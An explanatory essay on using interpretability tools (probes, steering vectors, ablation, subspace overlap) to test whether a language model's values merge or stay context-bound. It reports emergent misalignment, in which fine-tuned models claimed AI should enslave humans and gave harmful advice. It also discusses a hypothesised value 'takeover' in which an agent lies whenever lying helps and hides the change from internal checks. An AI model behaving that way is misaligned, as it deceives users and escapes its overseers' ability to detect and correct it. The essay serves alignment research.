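# Using interpretability to test whether a model's internal value representations merge or stay bound to context

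## Two accounts of how values change, and the tools for looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers read the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, look for patterns that correspond to something a person can name, and alter those patterns to see whether behaviour changes. Some have used these methods to study values. A value representation is an internal pattern that encodes how good or bad something is, or which standard applies, and that affects what the model does. A network may contain many such patterns, and whether they stay separate as training continues is an open question.

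Suppose a company trains a language model for two jobs. In customer support it is rewarded for being kind to upset people, and in purchasing for spending little. The company then trains it further, or has it reason at length about cases where kindness and thrift conflict, such as a refund that the rules do not require. Afterwards the model may still have two context-bound values, each influencing behaviour only in circumstances like those in which the model learned it. Or it may have one value, perhaps something like concern for everyone's welfare, with kindness and thrift as applications of it. In that case the values have merged, meaning that they depend on a common representation more than they did before. Ordinary conversations may not distinguish the two models, since both apologise to customers and look for the cheaper supplier. They are more likely to differ in a situation that resembles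 neither job.

### Shard theory and value systematization

The idea of many values, each tied to its own circumstances, comes from shard theory, an account of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates the theory with an example about friendship. Someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre activates. Credit assignment, the process by which a learner works out which of its own computations led to a reward, then strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that came before the smile, such as the decision to go out with the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a "shard", a contextual influence on decisions that pushes the person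 towards friends when friends are relevant and is otherwise inactive.

Little in this account is specific to brains, and *Shard Theory*, an overview from the same research programme, extends it to reinforcement-learning agents in general, which learn from reward which actions to take. In the discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 forum post by Turner and several collaborators, one co-author listed what the theory predicts about such agents. It predicts that they will have several goals that context activates, and that an observer who knows which past situations brought reward can predict which goal a new situation will activate. Each goal will also consist of smaller circuits that a researcher can influence one at a time. On this view, the company's model has a kindness shard that distressed customers activate and a thrift shard that prices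 activate. A distressed supplier might activate both or neither, depending on how far credit assignment generalized.

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a process that could undo this arrangement. He says an agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of some simpler value with a broader scope. He compares this to physicists coming to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Simpler beliefs must still fit the data, but values have no data to fit, so Ngo instead weighs simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about welfare. Their theory is much simpler than those intuitions and gives clear answers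 where they were vague, but it is less conservative because it commits utilitarians to conclusions that most people reject.

Ngo tentatively suggests mechanisms that could lead neural networks to systematize their values, and others that could prevent it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps during training, favours simple solutions, and developers usually strengthen that bias with further techniques. He points to grokking, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training data does dramatically better on new data after much more training. But because gradient descent takes small steps, it also tends to leave existing value representations in place. The model might also reason through a conflict between two goals, and training might then distil the conclusion into its weights. Ngo expects that AI systems may systematize their values much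 less than humans do. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. For example, fine-tuning a model in a world where money is the only resource could narrow a value like acquiring resources to acquiring money. He acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative.

### Settlement or takeover

The two accounts are more similar than they may look, and Ngo describes himself as sympathetic to talk of shards. They differ on what happens when an agent with several values reflects on how those values fit together. One possible outcome is a compromise in which the company's model, for example, balances kindness and thrift with a policy such as giving small refunds without argument and requiring a receipt for large ones. Each value would still guide the model in the same situations as before.

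The other is a takeover, in which the model comes to act on a general value built out of the old ones, and kindness survives only as long as it is useful. Ngo's example is a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts to lie whenever lying helps. In shard terms, he writes, negotiation can produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power, so he distrusts arguments based on shards that AI risk is very unlikely. The presence of a decent value early in training therefore does little to guarantee that it will keep its influence.

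A takeover might also be hard to detect. According to Ngo, a model's internal representations of good behaviour need not change much when good behaviour turns from an end into a means. An instrument that detects kindness inside the model could then give the same reading before and after, even though what activates the kindness representation would have changed. Ngo therefore thinks the distance between old and new weights is a poor measure of conservatism, and would prefer to ask which circuits caused a given output.

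The main dispute in the comments on his post is over why values would become systematized at all. One commenter grants that people systematize their values but observes that they mostly do so through explicit moral philosophy, which gives little reason to expect the same from gradient descent. The drive would then have to come from the agent itself. Suppose an agent cares about X, Y and Z, and notices that some simpler W generates all three. It has no obvious reason to start caring about W, which is at most a convenient shortcut, and it will occasionally check that the shortcut still serves X, Y and Z. For W to replace them, the agent would have to value systematization itself, strongly enough to outweigh whole groups of its other values.

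The commenter proposes that agents model the world at several levels of abstraction and translate their values from the detailed levels to the more abstract ones. If u scores detailed states of the world s, then the translated score of a coarser state S is the average of u over the detailed states consistent with S, or u′(S) = E[u(s) | S]. A liking for Alice and a liking for Bob both become a liking for people, and at a high enough level of abstraction there may be only one thing left to value. On this account, an ideal agent would remember that the translation is a summary, but humans forget this, which causes their values to drift.

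Ngo replies that discovering the higher level changes the lower one. Before Darwin, people had a notion, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Afterwards they realised that this notion had been underspecified. Ngo argues that conflicting moral rules are similarly underspecified. Until an agent systematizes them, it has no procedure for handling the conflict, and often no answer to a question like what counts as lying. It can keep its old values and put up with the gaps, or it can simplify and accept that the old values may change a lot. He thinks highly capable minds will have ways to notice and correct the parts of their thinking that make no sense.

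This explains why a reflective agent would revise its values where they conflict, but it is less clear that it explains why the agent would revise them any further. The commenter answered that people with conflicting rules hesitate and then act on whichever weighs more, which can be described as maximizing the sum of two utility functions. Ngo rejected that as a description of people who live by moral rules. Another participant pointed out that a conflict can be resolved by adding an exception for that situation, much as chess players add exceptions to their principles with experience. A model that learned this way would become more context-bound as it matured. The exchange ended without agreement, perhaps inevitably, because the participants were arguing about minds in general. In a particular trained network, researchers can examine the internal representations directly.

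### Reading and changing activations

When the company's model receives the message "My parcel never arrived", it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token.

In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, the layers share a running activation vector, the residual stream, which each of them reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, take this picture in part from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). If x is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is

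x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)),

where the attention block brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward block works on each token alone. Since everything arrives by addition, whatever layer 10 writes about the customer's distress is still available at layer 20, unless some layer in between cancels it.

A direction is a unit vector d in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or trait. If the model has a direction d for kindness, the dot product x·d measures how strongly the model represents kindness at the token whose activation vector is x. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models encode concepts such as sentiment or honesty as directions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), steering relies on this hypothesis.

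To find such a direction, a researcher can collect activations from kind and curt replies, label them, and fit a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives linear and logistic regression as typical examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

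Steering tests whether a model uses a representation. The researcher subtracts the average activation on curt replies from the average on kind ones to get a steering vector v. Adding v to the residual stream while the model writes changes each activation x to x + αv, where α sets the strength. If the purchasing assistant becomes considerate towards suppliers, the vector can influence conduct in a setting where the model never learned kindness. However, a large enough α may produce behaviour that the model would not have reached unaided.

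Ablation tests what a behavior depends on by deleting a direction from an activation or switching off a whole component. One can delete the kindness direction d from an activation x by replacing x with x − (x·d)d. If this stops the apologies but leaves the bargaining unchanged, kindness depended on that direction and thrift did not.

Unlike probes and steering vectors of this sort, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept beforehand. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them as nearly perpendicular directions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues present the SAE as a remedy for this. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, with most coefficients at zero. Each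 f is an SAE feature, and many features are interpretable. For example, one might activate on apologies and another on prices.

Fine-tuning updates a model's weights by training it further on new data. If the company fine-tunes its model on refund disputes, researchers can run the same prompts through the model before and after, and check whether kindness and thrift now depend on the same directions.

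### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, first described it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, but it also asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave harmful advice to people with innocent questions. On a selected set of questions, its answers were misaligned 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% with the later GPT-4.1. The team did not see this behaviour in models trained on secure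 code, models trained to comply with harmful requests, or models trained on the same insecure code where the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the broader misbehaviour depends on the intent that the training examples seem to imply.

An effect this broad suggests that the fine-tuning acted on something that many kinds of behaviour share. The effect also seems to depend on context. Misaligned answers became more frequent when the team asked for replies in the form of Python code, even in some models that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. Behaviour alone does not show whether fine-tuning made a single general change with a variable threshold or a collection of narrower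 changes.

### Several goals in a maze-solving network

An early attempt to find context-dependent goals inside a trained system used a far smaller network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Turner, examined a policy (a network that maps what an agent sees to an action) with 3.5 million parameters. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the top-right corner instead, and in some mazes went to neither. The team did not train the network further, so they could study which goals it had but not how goals change.

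In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, a modest gain over the 71.4% from predicting "cheese" every time. Straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after the team controlled for the number of steps. That distance wouldn't matter to an agent that only weighed reward against travel time, and the team concluded that the sight of nearby cheese activates the goal.

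About halfway through the network, the team found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activations followed the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the maze's layout. The team tested these channels by overwriting their activations with values from a second maze. This changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They then set a single activation in channel 55, one of 32,768 at that layer, to a large positive number, and the mouse often walked to the matching spot and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network contained other cheese-tracking circuits that the team had not found.

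Mini and colleagues also made steering vectors. In the forum post's toy example, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). Subtracting the real cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and adding a "top-right vector" drew it towards the top-right corner. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector did little. Applying the two effective interventions together produced both effects, which is roughly what one would expect if the two goals relied on different activations.

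It is less clear whether they had found goals. A reader of the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only record the agent's belief about where the cheese is. This objection has some support, because the cheese vector from one maze generally worked in another only if the cheese was at or near the same spot, and subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese. One reply was that any motivation, examined closely, will reduce to operations that do not look like motivation. A more specific reply was that several channels register the cheese, and each seems to start a computation that favours pursuit under slightly different conditions. That would be a form of gating, in which context determines whether a representation becomes active.

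*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, found components that sometimes pushed for the action leading to the cheese and sometimes for the one leading to the corner. The mouse took the action with the larger total push. The network still pursued two goals even though the same components served both, so finding shared components is weak evidence that values have merged.

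## What measurements would count as merging

If shared components are only weak evidence that two values have merged, better evidence has to answer two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the values share a representation, and whether that representation is active wherever it is relevant or only in certain contexts.

### Sharing and gating

A toy version of the company's model shows that the two answers can vary independently. Let k be how much an action would help the person the model is dealing with, and t how much money it would save. Let s equal 1 in customer support and 0 elsewhere, and p equal 1 in purchasing and 0 elsewhere. The network's activation h has coordinates along two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂, and the network takes the action if their sum is positive. Assume during training no money was at stake in customer support (t = 0) and nobody needed help in purchasing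 (k = 0).

| | Active only in the training contexts | Active everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate representations** | h = s·k·e₁ + p·t·e₂ (two context-bound values) | h = k·e₁ + t·e₂ (two values that apply everywhere) |
| **Shared representation** | h = (s·k + p·t)·e₁ (a shared direction behind a gate) | h = (k + t)·e₁ (one general value) |

All four networks behave identically in training, where the total is k in support and t in purchasing. In a new setting, such as a lease negotiation with a distressed landlord, the two networks on the left compute zero and do nothing, while the two on the right compute k + t. So behaviour in new settings can reveal a gate but not whether kindness and thrift share a direction.

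Internal measurements can miss the gate. Suppose a researcher finds the kindness direction in support and the thrift direction in purchasing. Both directions are e₁ in each network of the bottom row, so their cosine similarity is 1. A transferred ablation, which removes the direction found in support while the model is purchasing, eliminates thrift in both networks. Steering doesn't distinguish the networks either, because this gate acts before anything reaches e₁, so adding e₁ by hand in the new setting makes either network act. The researcher can distinguish them by presenting a case in the new setting where kindness matters and checking whether e₁ becomes active without intervention.

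A gate could also act later, between the shared direction and the output. In that case e₁ would be active in the new setting, but adding more of it would not change the output. Language models have something like this. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how much the output of four models responds to small movements of an activation in each direction. The response was concentrated in a small set of directions, and that set changed with the context. A researcher looking for gates therefore has to both read a direction and steer along it, in more than one context.

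Real gates are probably a matter of degree. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained models on well-behaved examples from one domain and then asked questions from another, where the same behaviour is harmful. The base model already represented the two kinds of question very similarly, and the new questions activated a misalignment feature. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes broad misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data, which looks like the bottom-left cell of the table. It cites earlier work on triggers that make a model switch languages. Those triggers largely activated the same attention heads that encode the output language in normal use, so a narrow gate can activate circuits that the model uses all the time.

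### Measures of sharing

The simplest measure of sharing is the cosine similarity of two directions a and b, which is a·b divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in d dimensions, its magnitude is typically about 1/√d, or 0.014 when d is 5,120.

If a value takes up several directions, the comparison is between subspaces. Let A and B be matrices whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. Then

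overlap(A, B) = (1/k)·‖AᵀB‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, so that ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. The overlap runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) gives it a concrete meaning. If one removes subspace A from the activations, the overlap is the share of squared length that B's directions lose on average. Whether the model's behaviour changes as well is a separate question.

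Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared four-dimensional subspaces in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream, so the baseline is 4/5,120, or about 0.0008.

Overlap figures from different papers are not always comparable. With k = 1, the overlap is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.26 is an overlap of 0.07. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) divides by the smaller dimension when the subspaces differ in size. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines of the angles between two subspaces rather than the squared cosines, which gives a higher figure unless the subspaces are identical or perpendicular.

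A third measure, effective dimension, estimates how many directions a set of vectors really spreads over. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes that capture as much of the variance as possible, one after another. If the variances along these axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio that Shafran and Geva use is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals n when n axes matter equally, and it approaches 1 when a single axis dominates. A low value for a large set of value directions would suggest that they share a few axes.

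Beating chance is too easy on all of these measures, partly because concepts may be crowded into few dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but the usable number may be far smaller. In Shafran and Geva's four models, the median effective dimension of the output's sensitivity was between 23 and 47. If value representations were confined to 25 dimensions, two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 4/25, or 0.16, which is 200 times Nadaf's baseline.

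The other reason is that many contrasts look similar across subjects. Nadaf's persona subspaces from four domains overlapped hundreds of times more than random subspaces did, but writing-style subspaces built the same way overlapped even more. Unrelated concepts measured the same way are therefore a better baseline than random vectors.

Probe transfer tests sharing by training a probe on one value and applying it to another. Suppose a probe that has learned to predict kindness ratings from support activations also predicts thrift ratings from purchasing activations. That would mean little if the kind actions happened to be the cheap ones. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, therefore compare the probe's accuracy with the correlation between the two targets themselves:

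excess transfer = corr(probe from A applied to B, target B) − corr(target A, target B).

Researchers estimated how much a model values various tasks from its choices between pairs of them, both as its default assistant persona and under prompts that gave it other personas. The evil persona's valuations had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If a probe trained on the assistant persona merely reproduced the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's valuations, but the correlation was +0.24. The probe must have picked up something that the two personas share.

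Causal substitution replaces part of one computation with the corresponding part of another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses it to compare models, by putting the outputs of a fine-tuned model's attention heads into the original model and tracing how much each contributes to a misalignment direction. In the company's model, one could find the thrift direction in purchasing and overwrite the activation along it with its value from a support case where a customer badly needs help. If kindness and thrift share the direction, the model should now treat a mediocre purchase as a bargain. If they are separate, the support case contributes little along that direction, and the model will rate the purchase no higher than before.

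### A worked example

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns, such as harm and fairness, and found that their directions had an average cosine of 0.26. It is not obvious whether that is a lot. Suppose six unit directions share one common component and are otherwise perpendicular:

wᵢ = √c·u + √(1−c)·vᵢ,

where u is the common unit vector and the vᵢ are perpendicular to u and to one another. The dot product of any two of these directions is then exactly c. So a cosine of 0.26 means that the common component carries 26% of each direction's squared length, and the other 74% is specific to that direction.

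Ablating u removes 26% of every direction's squared length, but ablating w₁ removes only c², or about 7%, of w₂'s. A researcher who ablates the kindness direction and sees little effect on thrift could therefore conclude that the two are separate, even though about a quarter of each one's squared length lies along u.

PCA can also hide the sharing. If one applies it to the six directions as they are, the first component captures a share of

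[1 + (6−1)c]/6 = (1 + 5 × 0.26)/6 ≈ 0.38,

compared with 1/6, or 0.17, when nothing is shared. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.379, and rightly says that this is the average cosine in another form and not a second piece of evidence. But PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean of the vectors. Since u is present equally in all six, the subtraction removes it completely, and what remains spreads evenly over five axes whatever the value of c. If the common component were larger in some directions than in others, some trace of it would survive, but much of the evidence would still be gone.

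Reblitz-Richardson counted the effective dimensions, meaning the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance, and found five at every layer. He notes that five is the maximum for six centred directions and that random directions reach it too. He still takes the result to rule out a collapse into one moral direction. The low cosines do rule that out, but the count doesn't seem to, because in the idealised case six directions with a cosine of 0.95 between them would also give five.

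The obvious estimate of the common component is the average of the six directions, but that average also includes part of what is specific to each. Removing it would take away 17% of each direction's squared length even if the six had nothing in common. It is safer to average five of the directions and test the result on the sixth, because removing that average takes nothing from the sixth if the directions have nothing in common.

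The way a researcher builds contrasts can create a common component. If every probe separates its concept from the same pool of neutral sentences, all the directions point away from that pool. When the concept activations aᵢ and aⱼ and the neutral activation n are mutually perpendicular and equally long, the differences aᵢ − n and aⱼ − n have a cosine of ½. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.53 for six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic, that shared a neutral pool, and 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences. He also used matched sentences for the moral concerns, so a shared pool doesn't explain their cosine of 0.26, although he grants that it might reflect emotional charge rather than morality.

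### Merging is a change

A single measurement cannot show merging, however carefully it is made. If kindness and thrift have a cosine of 0.26 today and had one of 0.6 before the refund training, they have been moving apart. Merging is an increase, so it takes a measurement before training and another after it, on the same prompts. It also takes a control fine-tune, because any further training may push activations in some common direction. With S as the chosen measure of sharing, the quantity of interest is

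(S after − S before) in the fine-tune under study − (S after − S before) in the control.

A good control for the company's model would use the same number of refund disputes, written in the same style, but in which the kind action is also the thrifty one. If sharing rises only when kindness and thrift conflict, resolving the conflict is the likely cause. The control matters because even harmless data can have surprising effects. In Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on ordinary chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code did.

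A change in noise can also look like merging. If an estimated direction has a cosine of r with the true one, and the errors in two such estimates are independent, the measured cosine is about r² times the true cosine. With r = 0.8, a true cosine of 0.26 shows up as 0.17. If fine-tuning makes both values easier to read and r rises to 0.95, the same true cosine shows up as 0.23, and the values seem to have converged. In an extreme case, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of only 0.06 at the start of pretraining, but the probes were performing at chance, so their directions carried no information about what the network shared. Researchers can check for this problem by re-estimating each direction from resampled data and reporting how stable it is.

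Even a real change in behaviour that runs through a shared direction may not be merging. Suppose fine-tuning makes the company's model more considerate towards everyone. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- **Amplification.** Kindness and thrift depended on a common direction before, and they depend on it to the same degree afterwards. Only the activation along it has grown.
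- **Recruitment.** The model already had a general representation of considerate people, perhaps from reading about them, and fine-tuning put it to use.
- **New merging.** Kindness and thrift depended on separate directions before training, and afterwards they depend on one that they share.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. If a pre-existing general representation takes over guiding thrift, the values have merged through recruitment. Amplification can also raise a cosine. In the worked example, doubling the length of the common component and leaving the rest unchanged raises the cosine from 0.26 to 0.58. Only an ablation before and after training can show whether behaviour now depends more on the common component.

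Some of the existing evidence favours recruitment. Nadaf extracted his persona subspace before the harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not have created it. But his starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so he could not tell where the subspace came from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions. The base models already had separable directions for five moral concerns, and post-training rewired this structure but did not introduce it. A study of only the post-trained models might have attributed the whole structure to post-training.

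### Telling takeover from settlement

Suppose the controls are in place and two values have come to share an evaluative direction. A settlement between them may need that shared direction as much as a takeover would. To decide whether a customer's relief is worth a twenty-dollar refund, the company's model has to compare relief with dollars, and the simplest way is to put both on one scale. Sharing a scale doesn't require sharing preferences. For example, the evil persona that Gilg and colleagues tested shares evaluative information with the assistant but often has opposite preferences.

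In a settlement, kindness and thrift each contribute to a common scale, which determines the action. After a takeover, the model is kind or thrifty because that serves a general value. Two ablations could distinguish these cases. Under takeover, removing the general direction should abolish both kindness and thrift, while removing the kindness direction should do little, because the general value would still lead to most of the same actions. Under settlement, the kindness direction keeps its own effect, so removing it should stop the apologies without affecting the bargaining.

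The second ablation matters most. If kindness and thrift affect behaviour only through a common scale, removing that scale will eliminate both effects, even under a perfectly fair settlement. Nadaf found that removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented both the broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. That result fits takeover and a shared scale equally well, and because the subspace was removed during training, it mainly concerns what the model could learn.

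The second ablation can mislead either way. Removing the kindness direction may do little because the model has other directions for kindness. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of redundancy in how models decline harmful requests, with several directions that each mediated refusal and barely affected one another. In one small model, removing four or more of them together broke down refusal more thoroughly than removing the standard refusal direction. A researcher who had removed only one might have concluded that refusal depended on something more general.

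The opposite error arises if the general value works through the old kindness representation. Removing the kindness direction will then stop the apologies, making a takeover look like a settlement. Removing the general direction and measuring the kindness direction, rather than the behaviour, helps distinguish the two. The kindness direction should still activate when a customer is upset if kindness merely feeds into a common scale, but it should activate less if it has become an instrument of the general value. The refusal paper's test for representational independence is a suitable measure. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Perpendicular directions often fail this test, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other.

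At least one result fits what settlement predicts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating features aligned with one of two categories of refusal mainly reduces refusals in that category, even though the standard refusal direction contains part of both. Any such test also needs a control that removes a random subspace of the same size, and a check that the model can still write coherently, because a model that produces gibberish will also produce fewer refusals.

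### How far to trust a direction

All of these measurements assume that a direction found by a probe or a subtraction is the model's representation of a value, which is often false. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on the Llama 2 7B chat model with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and on half the questions in some sets. They were more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make them pointed in similar directions. When those differences point in different directions, they largely cancel, and the resulting vector represents none of them well. This could happen with a context-bound value, for instance if kindness had one direction with customers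 and another with suppliers. A steering vector that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the value.

Braun also built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they contained instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across prompt types, but performed about equally well. Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular probes that all tracked the same preferences. A low cosine between the vectors for kindness and thrift could easily come from a difference in prompts, or from picking one of several adequate directions for each.

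The main worry with probes is that they detect something correlated with the value. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes for "factuality" and "ethics" on the model Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with no earlier conversation. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. Both probes flipped, classifying false answers as true and unethical answers as ethical. The researchers suspect that the probes had been detecting which answer the model treated as appropriate. If probes for kindness and thrift did the same, they would look alike even if the model represented the two values separately.

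Lampinen and colleagues tried to fix the factuality probe by including opposite-day examples in its training. In role-played conversations about the model's consciousness or spiritual powers, the improved probe's readings stayed steady for basic science questions but flipped for questions about the conversation's topic. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. When a probe's readings flip, it is hard to tell whether the model's representation of truth has changed or the probe has stopped measuring it.

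Probes also tend to find directions that the model barely uses. Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the directions that most affect the output. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The restricted probes seem better for studying merging, since a value representation has to affect what the model does.

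A concept's most effective direction may change from one context to the next, which makes merging harder to measure. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva calculated, separately in different contexts, the direction that would most promote words associated with the concept. In most of their models, the directions for a single concept had cosines below 0.2. A direction taken from another context achieved at most 40% of the alignment that the local one did. Comparing kindness in support with thrift in purchasing therefore changes both the value and the context. To separate the two effects, researchers also need to compare kindness in support with kindness in purchasing. If both cosines are 0.15, the directions for kindness and thrift differ no more than the two directions for kindness do.

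Relations between concepts may be more stable than the directions. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the activations for about 1,000 words moved when the prompt asked about, say, a word's category or the feelings it evokes. The words moved in many different directions, and the most common direction accounted for no more than 15% of the variation. Abstract words varied more than concrete ones, so words like "kindness" may be among the less stable. But the pattern of which words moved alike was similar across models, and the researchers could use one model's pattern to predict movements in another far better than chance.

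This suggests that one could look for merging without relying on any single direction, by measuring the similarities among a few dozen values in each context and checking whether fine-tuning changes the whole pattern. But Hu and colleagues mostly compared different models in the same context, so we still need to test whether the relations among values stay the same within one model as its context changes.

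## Probes across values and personas in an unchanged model

Measuring any merging requires a baseline. Several studies provide one by training probes on a model with fixed weights to test how much its representations of different values, or of the personas it can adopt, already overlap.

### Six moral concerns in the OLMo models

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, traces human moral judgment to six basic concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson probed for these concerns in three OLMo base models from the research institute Ai2. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

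He distinguishes three patterns that the six directions could form. In collapse, they nearly coincide, so the model represents only that something moral is at stake. In isolation, they are perpendicular and share nothing. In integration, they are distinct but share a component, and their angles reflect relationships known from moral psychology. The average cosine in the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts, which he classifies as integration. The other two models gave similar figures.

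The classification depends almost entirely on the cosines being positive. Moral foundations theory separates care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. The probes showed no sign of this grouping, and the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, crosses the two groups. However, six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10.

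The 0.26 figure also depends on the measurement method. Each probe in the smallest model has 2,049 parameters and was trained on 64 sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled those sentences 200 times, the directions in the later layers nearly always had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals, so they are fairly stable for this dataset. But subtracting average activations instead of training probes raised the average cosine at the first layer from 0.22 to 0.41.

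Changing the sentences mattered more. He re-estimated the directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 published vignettes that other researchers had written and validated. Each concern's new direction had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.21 with its old one. Within his own dataset, the same method gave a cosine of 0.41 between *different* concerns. Some of that 0.41 comes from a shared pool of neutral sentences, but his usual probes, which avoid this problem, still gave averages of 0.19 to 0.24 between different concerns in this model. Directions for the same concern from different texts thus agreed no better than directions for different concerns from the same texts. Anyone who compares a model before and after fine-tuning needs to use the same texts both times, and should repeat the comparison with a second set.

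Ai2 also publishes checkpoints from early in the smallest model's pretraining, and Reblitz-Richardson measured the directions at 37 of them.

| Training step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The early rise is hard to interpret because the probes were also becoming more reliable. The decline after step 5,000 is more informative because accuracy was flat by then, so the directions probably did move apart. Pretraining on ordinary text is very different from fine-tuning on conflicts between values, and perhaps only such fine-tuning brings values together. Still, a drift of 0.05 in training with no particular connection to values gives some idea of how large an effect a fine-tuning study would need to find.

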